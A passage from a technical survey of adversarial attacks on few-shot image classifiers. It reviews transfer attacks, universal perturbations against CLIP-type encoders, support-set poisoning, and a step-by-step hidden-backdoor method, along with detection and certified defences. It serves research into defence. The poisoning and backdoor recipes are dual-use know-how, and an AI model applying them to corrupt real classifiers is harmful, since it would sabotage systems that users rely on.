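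Extra attack steps may weaken transfer between unusually dissimilar models. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on VGG16, a convolutional network, and applied them to classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients. These features count the directions of brightness edges in each small region of the image, using a fixed formula that needs no training. Perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255 reduced the classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value. The single-step fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy more than ten-step PGD did on every one of these classifiers, and Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD overfits to the surrogate.

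The percentages make the attack look more damaging than it was. The four classical classifiers scored only 23% to 41% in cross-validation on clean images, where guessing gives 10%. The researchers also fitted the final classifiers to all the clean data and attacked those same training images. A nearest-neighbour classifier recognises its own training images very easily, and random noise of the same size could also make it misclassify some of them. Comparing the one-step and ten-step attacks is more informative because both were tested on the same classifiers.

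### Measured transfer between few-shot models

*Robust Few-Shot Ensemble Learning with Focal Diversity-Based Pruning* includes a direct test on few-shot classifiers. The surrogate was DeepEMD, which compares two images by how much the features of one must be rearranged to match those of the other. The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD on each query image, with ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, to push it towards a wrong class. They then tested five other models on the perturbed images in 5-way tasks.

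A matching network compares the query's embedding with each support embedding by cosine similarity, while a relation network uses a second trained network to compare them. SimpleShot trains an ordinary classifier, removes its last layer, and labels each query by its nearest neighbour among the support examples. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then on images perturbed using DeepEMD.

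| Target | mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | CUB, 1-shot | CUB, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 51.72%, 28.16% | 73.88%, 40.80% | 72.07%, 33.87% | 85.01%, 36.75% |
| Matching network | 50.89%, 31.59% | 68.13%, 42.02% | 73.49%, 32.38% | 83.64%, 36.25% |
| Relation network | 47.07%, 33.16% | 69.03%, 45.31% | 68.58%, 35.38% | 82.75%, 39.88% |
| MAML | 47.57%, 30.75% | 66.20%, 42.51% | 68.42%, 36.38% | 82.70%, 40.52% |
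| SimpleShot | 62.61%, 28.05% | 78.33%, 34.74% | 63.20%, 25.58% | 82.63%, 26.68% |

The attack transfers, but it is much weaker than a direct attack. Direct attacks on mini-ImageNet left every model with at most 0.65% accuracy, while under the transferred attack every model stayed above the 20% expected from guessing. The transferred attack removed between 48% and 89% of a model's advantage over chance. The lowest figure was for the relation network on 5-shot mini-ImageNet and the highest for SimpleShot on 5-shot CUB.

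The attacker in this test didn't know the targets' weights or how they compared images, but knew the rest. The surrogate was trained on the same classes as the targets, and PGD used the support set of the task. According to most of the paper, the surrogate also had the same 18-layer architecture, although some tables list a 12-layer encoder for DeepEMD. The seller in the marketplace example would know neither the training data nor the support images, so these figures probably overstate what the seller could achieve with a single surrogate.

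DeepEMD takes images of 84 by 84 pixels and the other models take 224 by 224, so the researchers presumably had to enlarge the perturbations. Enlarging blurs fine patterns, which may have weakened the attack. The prototypical network's accuracy on clean 5-shot tasks is 73.88% in the transfer results but 68.28% in the white-box results, so differences of a few points between the two experiments don't mean much.

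SimpleShot loses the most in all four columns. It is also the only target whose encoder, like DeepEMD's, was first trained as an ordinary classifier. The other four were trained on few-shot episodes from the start. Similar training may have given the two encoders similar gradients, which would raise r. But SimpleShot may also be more fragile, and the experiment can't separate these explanations because it has only one surrogate. Testing attacks made on SimpleShot and on a prototypical network against all the other models would show whether transfer depends on the training method.

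The researchers used the incomplete transfer as a defence. Their system, FusionShot, passes each query image to several few-shot models and combines their predictions with a small network trained on outputs from both clean and attacked images. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet it scored 59.74% under the DeepEMD attack, about 14 points more than the best single target. This shows that the models' errors differ enough for the combining network to correct some of them. However, the attack targeted only DeepEMD. An attacker with several few-shot models could lower all their margins at once, and a perturbation that fooled most of the ensemble would leave the combining network few correct predictions to use.

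The threat-image attack of Lei and colleagues ranged from almost total failure to almost total success on encoders other than its surrogate, so an attacker could learn very little about a particular target from the average result.

### Surrogates with other data and other classes

A real attacker may not know which images or categories the target was trained on. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have…*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues studied how to make the target output a chosen label that the surrogate was never trained on.

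The attacker first looks for a surrogate class that can stand in for one of the target's classes. To find it, the attacker passes ordinary images of the surrogate's classes through the target and records the labels it returns. If the target often labels lizards as snakes, then "lizard" can stand in for "snake". This step takes some queries to the target, but it is done only once, uses only clean images, and needs only the target's top label. The matches were mostly intuitive and hardly changed with the target's architecture, so an attacker could guess many of them.

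They then compute the perturbation on the surrogate in two different ways. An output-layer attack raises the surrogate's probability for the stand-in class. A feature attack, in the second sense of the term, works on the inner layers instead. For each chosen layer ℓ, they train a small model that estimates the probability that the layer's activations f_ℓ came from an image of the stand-in class y. The attack maximises

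(1/|L|) Σ_ℓ p(y | f_ℓ(x + δ)) + η · ‖f_ℓ(x + δ) − f_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖,

where L is the set of layers and η a weight. The first part makes the activations look like the stand-in class, and the second pushes them away from where they started.

To test this, Inkawhich and colleagues grouped ImageNet categories into 30 broad classes and gave 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to the targets. One split put related classes, such as different groups of dogs, on both sides, and a harder split mostly avoided this. They optimised each perturbation jointly on two surrogates, with ε = 16/255, and averaged the results over six target architectures. They also used ImageNet models as surrogates for classifiers of 365 kinds of place. The targets had labelled every image correctly before the attack. Each cell gives the share of images that received any wrong label, then the share that received the label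 the attacker chose.

| Wanted label | Stand-in | Test | Output-layer attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | Easier split | 26.3%, 6.2% | 75.8%, 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | Easier split | 31.6%, 12.3% | 69.8%, 56.5% |
| Beetle | Spider | Easier split | 24.5%, 2.5% | 45.9%, 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | Easier split | 25.2%, 1.1% | 59.9%, 2.1% |
| Large vehicle | Train | Harder split | 29.5%, 8.1% | 60.8%, 44.8% |
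| Spider | Insect | Harder split | 28.2%, 7.0% | 55.7%, 44.4% |
| Shoe shop | Shoe shop | Places | 58.0%, 3.5% | 94.8%, 80.8% |
| Campsite | Mountain tent | Places | 56.0%, 2.0% | 88.9%, 59.5% |

The feature attack does much better in every row. An output-layer attack is designed to push an image across the surrogate's class boundaries, which the target doesn't have. The inner layers represent textures and shapes more directly, and those that both networks use are more likely to affect the target's output. But a good stand-in doesn't guarantee success. In the boat example, the feature attack caused errors on 59.9% of images, but the target classified only 2.1% as large vehicles. Success also depended heavily on the starting image. With "snake" as the wanted label, the attack succeeded on 84% of monkey photographs and 32% of clothing photographs.

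In few-shot learning, an attacker who knows the class names can collect a few photographs of each class and build prototypes on the surrogate. The surrogate can therefore have a head for almost any class, and no stand-in is needed. The attack still depends on whether the two encoders respond to the same pixels, which is harder to ensure. The experiment is somewhat encouraging for the attacker, since attacks built on surrogates that had learned none of the targets' classes still caused errors on most images. In the two splits, though, both sides drew their photographs from ImageNet, which may have made their features more alike than those of a private encoder and a public one. The targets were also ordinary classifiers, trained on thousands of images per class.

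Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, train a generator without class labels. The generator takes two photographs, one to perturb and one that shows what the target model should recognize instead. It learns to minimize the cosine distance between the two images' activations in a middle layer of the surrogate, compared position by position. The method resembles Lei and colleagues' use of a threat image, but here the attacker does not have the target's encoder.

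They trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes, with ε = 16/255, and tested it on the other 800. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the generator produced the target label on 56.90% of images for ResNet-152, a deeper network from the same family. The rate was 33.40% for VGG19 and 8.87% for a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture. Random answers would succeed 0.1% of the time. The 800 test classes were new to the generator but not to the surrogate, which had learned to recognise all 1,000.

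Tests on other datasets come closer to the seller's problem. On fine-grained classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars, the attack's success rate ranged from 4.83% to 21.11%, depending on the surrogate and the target. Two earlier methods never exceeded 1.81%. The bird dataset, CUB, has 200 species, so random answers would succeed 0.5% of the time. The attack succeeded on 5.91% to 12.84% of CUB images, so it has some control over the label.

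The results on broader categories are much weaker. Gonçalves and colleagues report scores of 8.95% to 13.09% on CIFAR-10 and 5.80% to 6.69% on STL10. These are hardly evidence of control, because each dataset has ten classes and an attack that gave every image the same label, regardless of the attacker's target, would score 10%. Scores on house-number digits were somewhat higher, at 15.72% to 19.26%. Lei and colleagues, using the target's own encoder, steered nearly every image on CIFAR-10. The two experiments differ in several ways, but most of that gap probably comes from not having the encoder.

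### Perturbations that carry across CLIP-type encoders

Dozens of CLIP-type encoders are public, so an attacker who can't identify the one in use can optimise a perturbation against many of them. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) do this with a universal perturbation in *X-Transfer Attacks*. They minimise the cosine similarity between each image's clean and perturbed embeddings, averaged over images and surrogate encoders. The similarity is computed separately on each encoder, so the surrogates can have embeddings of different lengths. The loss doesn't use a classifier.

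Running 64 encoders at every step would be expensive. X-Transfer therefore picks a few each time, giving encoder i the score

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where Rᵢ is a running average of how well the encoder has resisted the perturbation, nᵢ counts how often it has been picked, and n counts all the picks so far. The encoders with the highest scores supply the gradient for the next step. The first term favours encoders that the perturbation does not yet fool, and the second makes sure that the others get a turn.

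The toy example shows why several surrogates can help. The surrogate that halves its second output has pixel slopes of (4, −1.5, 2.5), with the wrong sign at the third pixel. Another surrogate, which halves its first output instead, has slopes of (1, −6, −5). Their average is (2.5, −3.75, −1.25), which has all three signs right. The second surrogate's signs are also all right, but an attacker who can't see the target can't tell which of the two to trust.

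Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations, limited to 12/255, on nine encoders that were not among the surrogates. Five were OpenAI's original CLIP models, and four were models that other groups had trained with different recipes and data. The classifier had no labelled images, so it compared each image's embedding with the embeddings of the class names, a method known as zero-shot classification. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that the perturbations removed, averaged over the nine encoders.

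| Surrogates available | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Cars | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | 31.2% | 26.3% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 52.1% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 86.9% | 62.8% | 60.0% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 87.6% | 63.4% | 64.6% | 75.6% |

The relative drop in accuracy doesn't correct for chance. If a classifier with 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 loses 87.6% of that accuracy, it is left with about 11%. Guessing would get 10%, so the attack can hardly lower accuracy further. On ImageNet, accuracy from guessing is negligible, and the encoders kept more than a third of their accuracy.

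Most of the improvement comes from having more surrogates. With 16 available, attacks using randomly picked surrogates removed 66.9% of accuracy, only 2.3 points less than attacks using surrogates picked by score. Gupta and colleagues found that extra source networks did not improve transfer, but their networks differed only in their random starting points, so each new one added little. The CLIP surrogates differ in architecture and training data. Architecture matters, because perturbations made on convolutional encoders transferred poorly to vision transformers, while transformers were usable surrogates for convolutional targets.

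An attack built for one encoder can have almost no effect on another. AdvCLIP, a 2023 method that shares some authors with AdvEncoder, reduced accuracy by about 3% on average across the same nine encoders. Huang and colleagues took its perturbations from the published code, so the two methods weren't trained under identical conditions. Their own single-surrogate attack still reduced accuracy by 48.4%, which suggests that the choice of loss and surrogate matters a great deal even before the attacker adds more models.

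They also applied the perturbations to four systems that feed the output of a CLIP-type encoder into a language model. Again, none of the encoders were in the surrogate pool. With 64 surrogates, the attack removed 64.1% of BLIP2's captioning score and 29.6% of LLaVA's on a common set of photographs. It removed only 4.0% of MiniGPT-4's accuracy on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. A perturbation that moves the embedding on an unseen encoder may therefore do a lot of harm or almost none, depending on the system that uses the embedding.

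Few-shot classifiers use a head built from labelled images, which Huang and colleagues did not include in their tests of classification, retrieval, captioning and question answering. Zero-shot classification is similar, but its prototypes are the embeddings of class names. The attack loss doesn't depend on either the image prototypes or the text prototypes, so a perturbation that moves embeddings far enough should often work on both kinds of classifier. But the two kinds of prototype lie in different places in the embedding space, so a shift that crosses the boundary between two class names may not cross the boundary between two sets of photographs. Heads such as the one by Bensaid and colleagues fall between these two cases because they treat the class name as one more example.

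A test would need little new work, because Huang and colleagues have published their perturbations as a collection called X-TransferBench. One could add them to the query images of 5-way tasks, run the tasks on a CLIP encoder that was not used to make the perturbations, and compare the accuracy with the 20% expected from random guessing. The marketplace seller could use the same files without training anything.

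## Poisoned support sets and their failure to transfer

*Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) attacks few-shot classifiers by poisoning their support sets. The attacker has the trained model, its adaptation rule and the support set, but no query images.

### Attacking a learner through its examples

The MetaAttacker algorithm uses the clean support images in place of the missing queries. It perturbs some of the support images, adapts the model to the altered set, and measures the adapted model's loss on the original set. It then changes the pixels to raise that loss. The hope is that a classifier that fails on the clean support images will also fail on other images of the same classes.

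The attacker may change only a few of the 25 images in a 5-way 5-shot task, so the choice of images matters. Trying every possible set of ten would take more than three million attacks. MetaAttacker instead attacks each image alone, keeps the one that does the most damage, looks for the best second image to add to it, and continues in the same way. Choosing ten images this way takes 205 attacks.

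The table shows MAML's accuracy on mini-ImageNet with ε = 8/255. Xu and colleagues counted only tasks on which the clean model scored above 55%.

| Support images perturbed, out of 25 | MAML with one gradient step | MAML with ten gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 22.8% |

Perturbing a single image lowered the one-step model's accuracy by 15 points, while random noise on ten images lowered it by about one. With ten perturbed images, the model did worse than guessing. Adapting from random starting weights would have given 23.4%, so the poisoning had erased all of MAML's gains from training. Omniglot's handwritten characters were again harder to attack, and the one-step model still scored 61.4% with ten perturbed images and a much larger ε of 0.3.

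Xu and colleagues also tried attacking a single class. When they perturbed all five of its support images, MAML recognised only around 10% of its later images. They could also attack one class by perturbing the support images of another, for instance by changing pictures of dogs to make the model fail on cats. This cross-class attack worked best when MAML took one gradient step, presumably because every support image contributes to that step and the step changes weights that all classes share. It hardly worked on prototypical networks, where a picture of a dog can move only the dog prototype.

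All these attacks were white-box, and Xu and colleagues left the black-box case to future work.

### Joint poisoning and the swap attack

Oldewage and colleagues studied that case in 2022. They believed theirs was the first poisoning attack on trained few-shot classifiers, overlooking the work of Xu and colleagues, but they added tests on other encoders and a baseline that needs little compute. Most of their experiments use Simple CNAPS, a version of CNAPs that classifies by prototypes. It has an 18-layer encoder and, like CNAPs, rescales the encoder's feature maps for each task.

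Their main attack runs PGD on all the poisoned images together, usually for 100 rounds. In each round, the attacker adapts the model to the whole support set, including any clean images, and measures its loss on the seed query set, which contains the attacker's own labelled images. The attacker then backpropagates through the adaptation to get the gradient of that loss with respect to every poisoned pixel. Optimizing the images jointly allows them to "collude": one image can corrupt the adaptation network's output while another displaces a prototype.

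The baseline, called the *swap attack*, ignores the learning process. The attacker adapts the model to a clean support set, perturbs some query images until this fixed classifier gets them wrong, and then uses those images, with their true labels, as support examples. This takes less computation, but one would expect it to be a weak poison because its objective doesn't account for later images.

The two attacks can push the same image in opposite directions. In the toy classifier, class A has support embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 0), class B has its prototype at (0, 3), and the query image at (1.5, 1) has a margin of 5 in favour of A. Suppose the attacker perturbs A's second support image with ε = 0.5. The swap attack treats this image as a query and moves it towards B, from (3, 0) to (3, 1). A's prototype moves to (2, 0.5), which is closer to the query image, and the margin rises to 5.75. A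 joint attack computed for that query image instead moves the support image to (3, −1). The prototype then moves away from the query image to (2, −0.5), and the margin falls to 3.75.

The swapped image still causes errors, but in the other class, B. For example, an image of B with the embedding (1, 1.7) was closer to B's prototype before the swap and is now labeled A.

With full access, the joint attack is far stronger. The next table gives the accuracy of Simple CNAPS on parts of Meta-Dataset when the attacker controls 20% of each class's examples. The perturbation limit is ε = 0.05, or about 13/255. Quick Draw contains rough sketches, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

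| Dataset | Clean | Joint attack, seed queries | Joint attack, unseen queries | Swap attack, unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 78.7% |
| Quick Draw | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| MNIST | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

The difference between the two joint-attack columns shows how closely the poison fits the attacker's own query images. It is 7 points on Aircraft and 17 on Flowers, so most of the damage carries over to images the attacker never saw. An attacker who has the encoder therefore doesn't need to know which images the classifier will later receive.

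### The same poison on another encoder

Oldewage and colleagues tested the poisoned images on two other models. The surrogate was Simple CNAPS with an encoder called ResNet-18 A. The first target used the same encoder with task-specific rescaling switched off. The second used ResNet-18 B, a separate network of the same type, trained on the same data under similar conditions and also without rescaling. These differences between surrogate and target are small compared with those a real attacker would face.

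The results below are for CIFAR-100 with ε = 0.3, or about 77/255.

| Share of support set poisoned | Model | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Surrogate | 54.2% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| All | A without rescaling | 50.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| All | B | 39.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| Half | Surrogate | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Half | A without rescaling | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| Half | B | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

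If the attacker controls every example, the poison transfers well. If half the examples are clean, the joint attack still removes 93% of the surrogate's accuracy but only 28% of B's. It also no longer outperforms the swap attack, which uses no information about the learning process.

The clean half of the support set has almost no effect on the surrogate but a large effect on the other models. This is probably because the joint attack positions the poisoned embeddings to outweigh the particular clean examples in the same support set. Another encoder embeds both the clean and the poisoned images differently, so the poisoned embeddings may no longer outweigh the clean ones.

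Even A without rescaling, which has the same main weights as the surrogate, keeps 32.7% accuracy. Part of the attack may therefore work by corrupting the rescaling, and that part can't affect a target that doesn't rescale its feature maps.

A poison is also harder to transfer than a query perturbation. Both work only if most of the important pixels need to move in the same direction for the surrogate and the target. But a perturbed query image only has to move its own embedding across a boundary, while a poisoned image has to move a prototype, and the clean examples of its class dilute its effect. If two thirds of the poison's strength survives the change of encoder and half of the class's examples are clean, the prototype moves about a third as far as it would in a white-box attack on the whole class.

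On ImageNet, surprisingly, the swap attack lowered accuracy three to five times as much on other models as on the surrogate it was made for. The surrogate was A without rescaling, and ε was 0.1, or about 25/255. The swap attack lowered the surrogate's accuracy only from 54.1% to 50.9%, but it lowered B's from 45.7% to 35.7% and that of A with rescaling from 58.1% to 41.1%. The joint attack lowered the surrogate's accuracy to 16.0%, but B's only to 41.8%.

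Ordinary transfer can't explain this, since a transferred attack should lose strength rather than gain it. The swap attack isn't designed to poison the support set, so its effect on the surrogate is partly accidental. In the toy example, it even helped one query image. The same pixels may happen to do more harm on an encoder that maps them to a different embedding.

Random noise of the same size might also have caused some of the damage, but Oldewage and colleagues report no test of this. Their ImageNet attacks may not have been well tuned, because raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 weakened the joint attack on the surrogate, leaving 20.1% accuracy instead of 16.0%. In any case, an attacker can't judge a poisoned support set by testing it on the surrogate.

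### Mismatch and overfitting

Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor transfer. The surrogate and the target may have different boundaries between the classes, so that a poison designed for one model's boundaries fails against the other's. The attack may also overfit by relying on details specific to the surrogate or to the clean support images. They tested each explanation by trying a remedy that ought to work if that explanation were true.

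To reduce the mismatch, they replaced the true labels of the surrogate's support images with the labels that the target assigned to them, so that the surrogate would divide up the images as the target does. Then they computed both attacks on this realigned surrogate.

They tried three remedies for overfitting.

- In a *hot start*, the attacker spends the first half of the rounds on an ordinary query attack and the second half on the joint attack. This starts the joint attack in the region that the swap attack finds, which might depend less on the encoder.
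- In *shuffling*, different clean images move in and out of the support set while the attack runs, so the poison can't depend on any particular ones.
- In *dropout*, the attacker randomly switches off or disturbs parts of the surrogate during the attack. Oldewage and colleagues did this in three ways, all of them to the rescaling numbers.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 B on CIFAR-100 with ε = 0.3. Half of the support set is poisoned unless stated otherwise. Clean accuracy varies between rows because the experiments used different tasks or labels.

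| Remedy | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| Relabelling | 43.9% | 19.2% | 21.4% |
| Shuffling | 41.3% | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| Shuffling, 20% poisoned | 55.1% | 51.7% | 48.4% |
| Dropout, whole blocks | 42.3% | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| Dropout, single layers | 38.3% | 26.5% | 30.5% |
| Dropout, Gaussian noise | 39.0% | 27.1% | 29.9% |

With relabelling, the joint attack removed 56% of B's accuracy instead of 28%, and the swap attack removed 51% instead of 25%. Dropout increased the joint attack's effect by at most 1.4 points, and shuffling didn't help. When the attacker controlled only 20% of the images, the joint attack lowered B's accuracy by only 3.4 points. Hot starts, tested on ImageNet, left accuracy on the other encoders the same or slightly higher. At ε = 0.1, for example, B scored 43.1% under the hot-started attack and 41.8% under the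 plain one.

These results favour mismatch but don't rule out overfitting, because the remedies for it were mild. The dropout rates were between 0.5% and 2%, and dropout didn't affect the encoder's main weights, which are what differ between A and B. Optimising the poison on several encoders at once would be a stronger test. Huang and colleagues greatly improved their universal perturbations by adding surrogates, but Oldewage and colleagues always used a single surrogate.

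A mismatch in labels can't fully explain the failure to transfer either. After relabelling, the joint attack left 19.2% accuracy on B, compared with 4.0% on the surrogate. Two models can agree on the labels of the support images while their encoders respond to different pixels.

Relabelling also requires access that a poisoner may lack. The target has to label the support images, so it must already have learned some version of the task. The marketplace seller has to act before the classifier exists, so they could only get such labels from a substitute trained through their own account, which would require model calls.

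Oldewage and colleagues conclude that the joint attack never transfers significantly better than the swap attack. But their 95% confidence intervals suggest that it did slightly better with relabelling and with two of the three kinds of dropout, where its interval lies entirely below the swap attack's. The swap attack did clearly better on ImageNet and with 20% of the images poisoned. Neither attack is consistently better, and the differences between them are small compared with how much effectiveness both lose when the encoder changes.

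All the transfer figures come from one learner. Oldewage and colleagues mention similar outcomes for attacks on MAML, prototypical networks and CNAPs, but give no numbers. The other conditions mostly helped the attacker, because the encoders had the same architecture and training data, the attacker usually controlled half of the support set, and ε was between three and ten times the usual 8/255. The attack would probably do less damage to a private encoder with a different design. The seller, who controls one knife photograph out of five, is closest to the 20% row in the table, where even an ε of 0.3 had little effect.

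### Poison that survives a change of task

Poisoned support images remain much more effective when the encoder stays the same and only the task changes. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of task transfer in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*. Their attacker replaces all five support images of one class, aiming to make the classifier fail on that class whatever other classes appear with it.

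At each PGD step, they drew new classes to accompany the attacked one and new support and query images for every class, keeping only the five attacked images fixed. The perturbation therefore had to work across many tasks. Hu and colleagues similarly use proxy tasks to make a universal perturbation work across tasks. The perturbation was limited to ε = 12/255, and the attacker had the model's weights.

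They tested the attack on a relation network and on a cross-attention network, which compares images after weighting the regions that matter for each pair. On new tasks that included the five poisoned images, the networks misclassified a very high share of the class's queries. When the stored perturbations were added to five new photographs of the same class, for which the attack had not been optimised, the success rate fell, though it stayed high for some classes.

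*Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, a longer 2021 study by the same researchers, added prototypical networks and lowered ε to 6/255 and 3/255. The five original images remained about as harmful on new tasks, but the perturbations weakened more when they were moved to new photographs.

The longer study also shows where poisoned images lie in the embedding space. The researchers classified one of a class's five support images using the other four, alongside examples of other classes. On mini-ImageNet, a prototypical network's accuracy was 67.9% with clean images and 99.9% with poisoned ones. The cross-attention network's accuracy rose from 78.3% to 100%. The five poisoned images form a tight cluster, but away from real images of the class. The cluster stays there when other classes join the task, which explains why the attack still works. The same images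 need not form such a cluster under a new encoder.

A poisoned set made for a public encoder could therefore threaten victims for a long time. Someone could upload five poisoned photographs of a class to a shared collection, and anyone who used them with that encoder would get a classifier that fails on that class, regardless of the other classes in the task.

### Backdoors in a support set

A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning. The classifier works normally until an image contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*, then gives the label the attacker wants. In *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) began by applying six existing backdoor methods to few-shot tasks. With so few examples, the classifier learned the real classes or the trigger, but not both. The attacks were also easy to notice, because a mislabelled image or an odd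 patch stands out among 25 photographs.

Their own method never shows the trigger to the person who builds the classifier.

1. Optimise a patch of 16 by 16 pixels so that adding it to any image moves the image's embedding as far as possible.
2. Perturb the support images of the wanted class, within 8/255, so that their embeddings approach those of images carrying the patch.
3. Perturb the support images of the other classes so that their embeddings move away from those of images carrying the patch.
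4. Let the victim train on these images, which have correct labels and look normal.
5. Add the visible patch to a query image when the wanted label is needed.

Steps 2 and 3 include a penalty for moving too far from the original embedding, which keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary images. The patch covers less than 4% of an 84-by-84-pixel image.

| Few-shot model, 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet | Clean accuracy, before and after | Patched images given the wanted label |
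|---|---|---|
| New classifier on a pre-trained encoder | 71.4%, 65.5% | 89.1% |
| MAML | 65.2%, 63.6% | 81.2% |
| Prototypical network | 69.9%, 61.6% | 60.1% |

On models with a clean support set, the patched images got the attacker's target label between 17% and 19% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The backdoor also succeeded 77.1% of the time with one example per class. It still succeeded 77.5% of the time after the victim retrained the classifier for ten rounds on clean images from another dataset.

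The attacker needs the victim's pre-trained encoder, knowledge of how the victim will adapt it, and the ability to perturb every support image and put the patch on later query images. Liu and colleagues describe the white-box setting as a limitation and leave backdoors without knowledge of the model to future work. The encoder is easy to obtain if the victim downloaded a public one. If it is private, the attacker would have to compute both the patch and the hidden perturbations on a surrogate. The backdoor would then depend on the target model placing patched images and perturbed examples close together. The results of Oldewage and colleagues give little reason to expect this when the attacker controls only part of the support set.

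Backdoors also have a legitimate use. Liu and colleagues suggest that owners of photographs could plant a backdoor in them and later check whether someone had trained a model on them without permission.

### Detecting poisoned examples

Poisoned images form tight clusters, which suggests a way to detect them. Tan and colleagues alter some of the examples with a filter, then check how the examples are classified. Accuracy within the cluster alone does not reveal the poisoning, because a model matches poisoned examples to each other more accurately than it matches clean ones.

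For a class with five examples, the detector sets one aside as a test image and uses the other four as a small support set. It records the classifier's raw scores for the test image. Then it passes the four examples through a filter, recomputes the scores, and adds up the absolute differences. If h is the classifier, r the filter, S the four examples and q the test image, the suspicion score is

U = ‖h(r(S), q) − h(S, q)‖₁.

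A good filter barely changes the embeddings of clean images, so U stays low. Adversarial perturbations tend to be fragile, so filtering four of the five poisoned images moves their embeddings away from that of the unfiltered one, and U rises. The user raises an alarm when U exceeds a threshold, which they can set from clean examples alone, for instance so that 5% of clean sets exceed it.

The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Training it only to reproduce pixels gave poor detection. Tan and colleagues therefore also trained it to preserve the few-shot encoder's embeddings, which they weighted much more heavily than the pixels in the loss. With this filter, the probability that a poisoned set scored higher than a clean one was between 97.4% and 99.9% across two models, two datasets and two attacks. Counting label changes instead of measuring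 score changes worked much less well, giving probabilities between 32.6% and 72.3% on the relation network, where 50% is guessing.

*Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* found that, among simpler filters, smoothing each pixel with its neighbours worked fairly well but adding random noise was unreliable. Detection was also weaker when the attacker had poisoned only one of the five examples. If that example is the one set aside as the test image, the detector never filters it. Averaging over all five choices of test image should help, and a single poisoned image also does less damage.

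Tan and colleagues computed their attacks without accounting for the detector. An attacker who knew the filter could include it in the optimisation and look for images that keep their positions after filtering. An attack of that kind made Khan and Krawczyk's defence partly less effective. The detector is also untested on poison made for another encoder. Such poison might not form a clear cluster on the target, which would make it harder to detect as well as less harmful.

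### Certificates that don't depend on the attacker's knowledge

A certificate proves that a prediction would stay the same however an attacker changed T of the support examples, so the defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker will try. *FCert* describes its method as the first certified defence against poisoning in few-shot classification. The method classifies an image by its distances to the support examples, but discards the most extreme distances in each class before averaging the rest.

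Suppose an image's distances to the five examples of class A are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and its distances to those of class B are 4, 5, 6, 6 and 8. The method drops the smallest and largest distance in each class and averages the rest. The averages are 2.33 for A and 5.67 for B, so the method labels the image A.

If an attacker can replace one example with anything, the worst they can do to A is swap its nearest example for one that is extremely far away. The distances become 2, 2, 3, 4 and a huge number. The method drops the huge number and one of the 2s, so the average is 3. The worst they can do to B is put an example right on top of the image, which makes the distances 0, 4, 5, 6 and 6 and the average 5. A still wins in either case, so the certificate for T = 1 holds. With an ordinary average, the single distant example could have made A's distance as large as the attacker wanted.

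Replacing two examples in class A would break this certificate, because the method drops only one distance at each end and would keep the other huge one. Dropping two at each end would fix that but leave only one distance for classification. More generally, the method can't protect a class once the attacker controls half or more of its examples.

In tests with CLIP and DINOv2 on three image datasets, FCert was about as accurate as existing few-shot methods when there was no attack, and it needed a similar amount of computation. The researchers also prove that their guarantee is tight, meaning nobody could certify more changes for this classifier without further assumptions.

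Lai and colleagues' method, LeFCert, extends the idea to encoders that also embed text. Their attacker knows everything about the data and the model but can't change the embeddings of the class names, which are outside the support set. LeFCert combines the trimmed distances with the image's similarity to the class names, and gives the names more weight when the support examples match them.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose label no attack within the limit can change. On tiered-ImageNet with three altered examples, LeFCert reached 92% and FCert 70%. The class names that LeFCert uses also improve accuracy when there is no attack. On 5-way 10-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, LeFCert scored 98% and FCert 88%.

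Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum, which white-box tests don't provide, so within its limits it holds whether or not an attack transfers. If 92% of test images have a certificate for three altered examples, no attacker who alters three examples can push accuracy below 92%, whether they computed the poison on the target's own encoder, computed it on a surrogate or found it by luck.

The plain certificate is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can choose a different poisoned support set for each test image, while a real attacker must use one set for all of them. A variant called LeFCert-C certifies many images together under one shared budget. With four altered examples on CIFAR-FS, it certified 94% of test images, compared with 37% for FCert. It can check 100 images within seven seconds.

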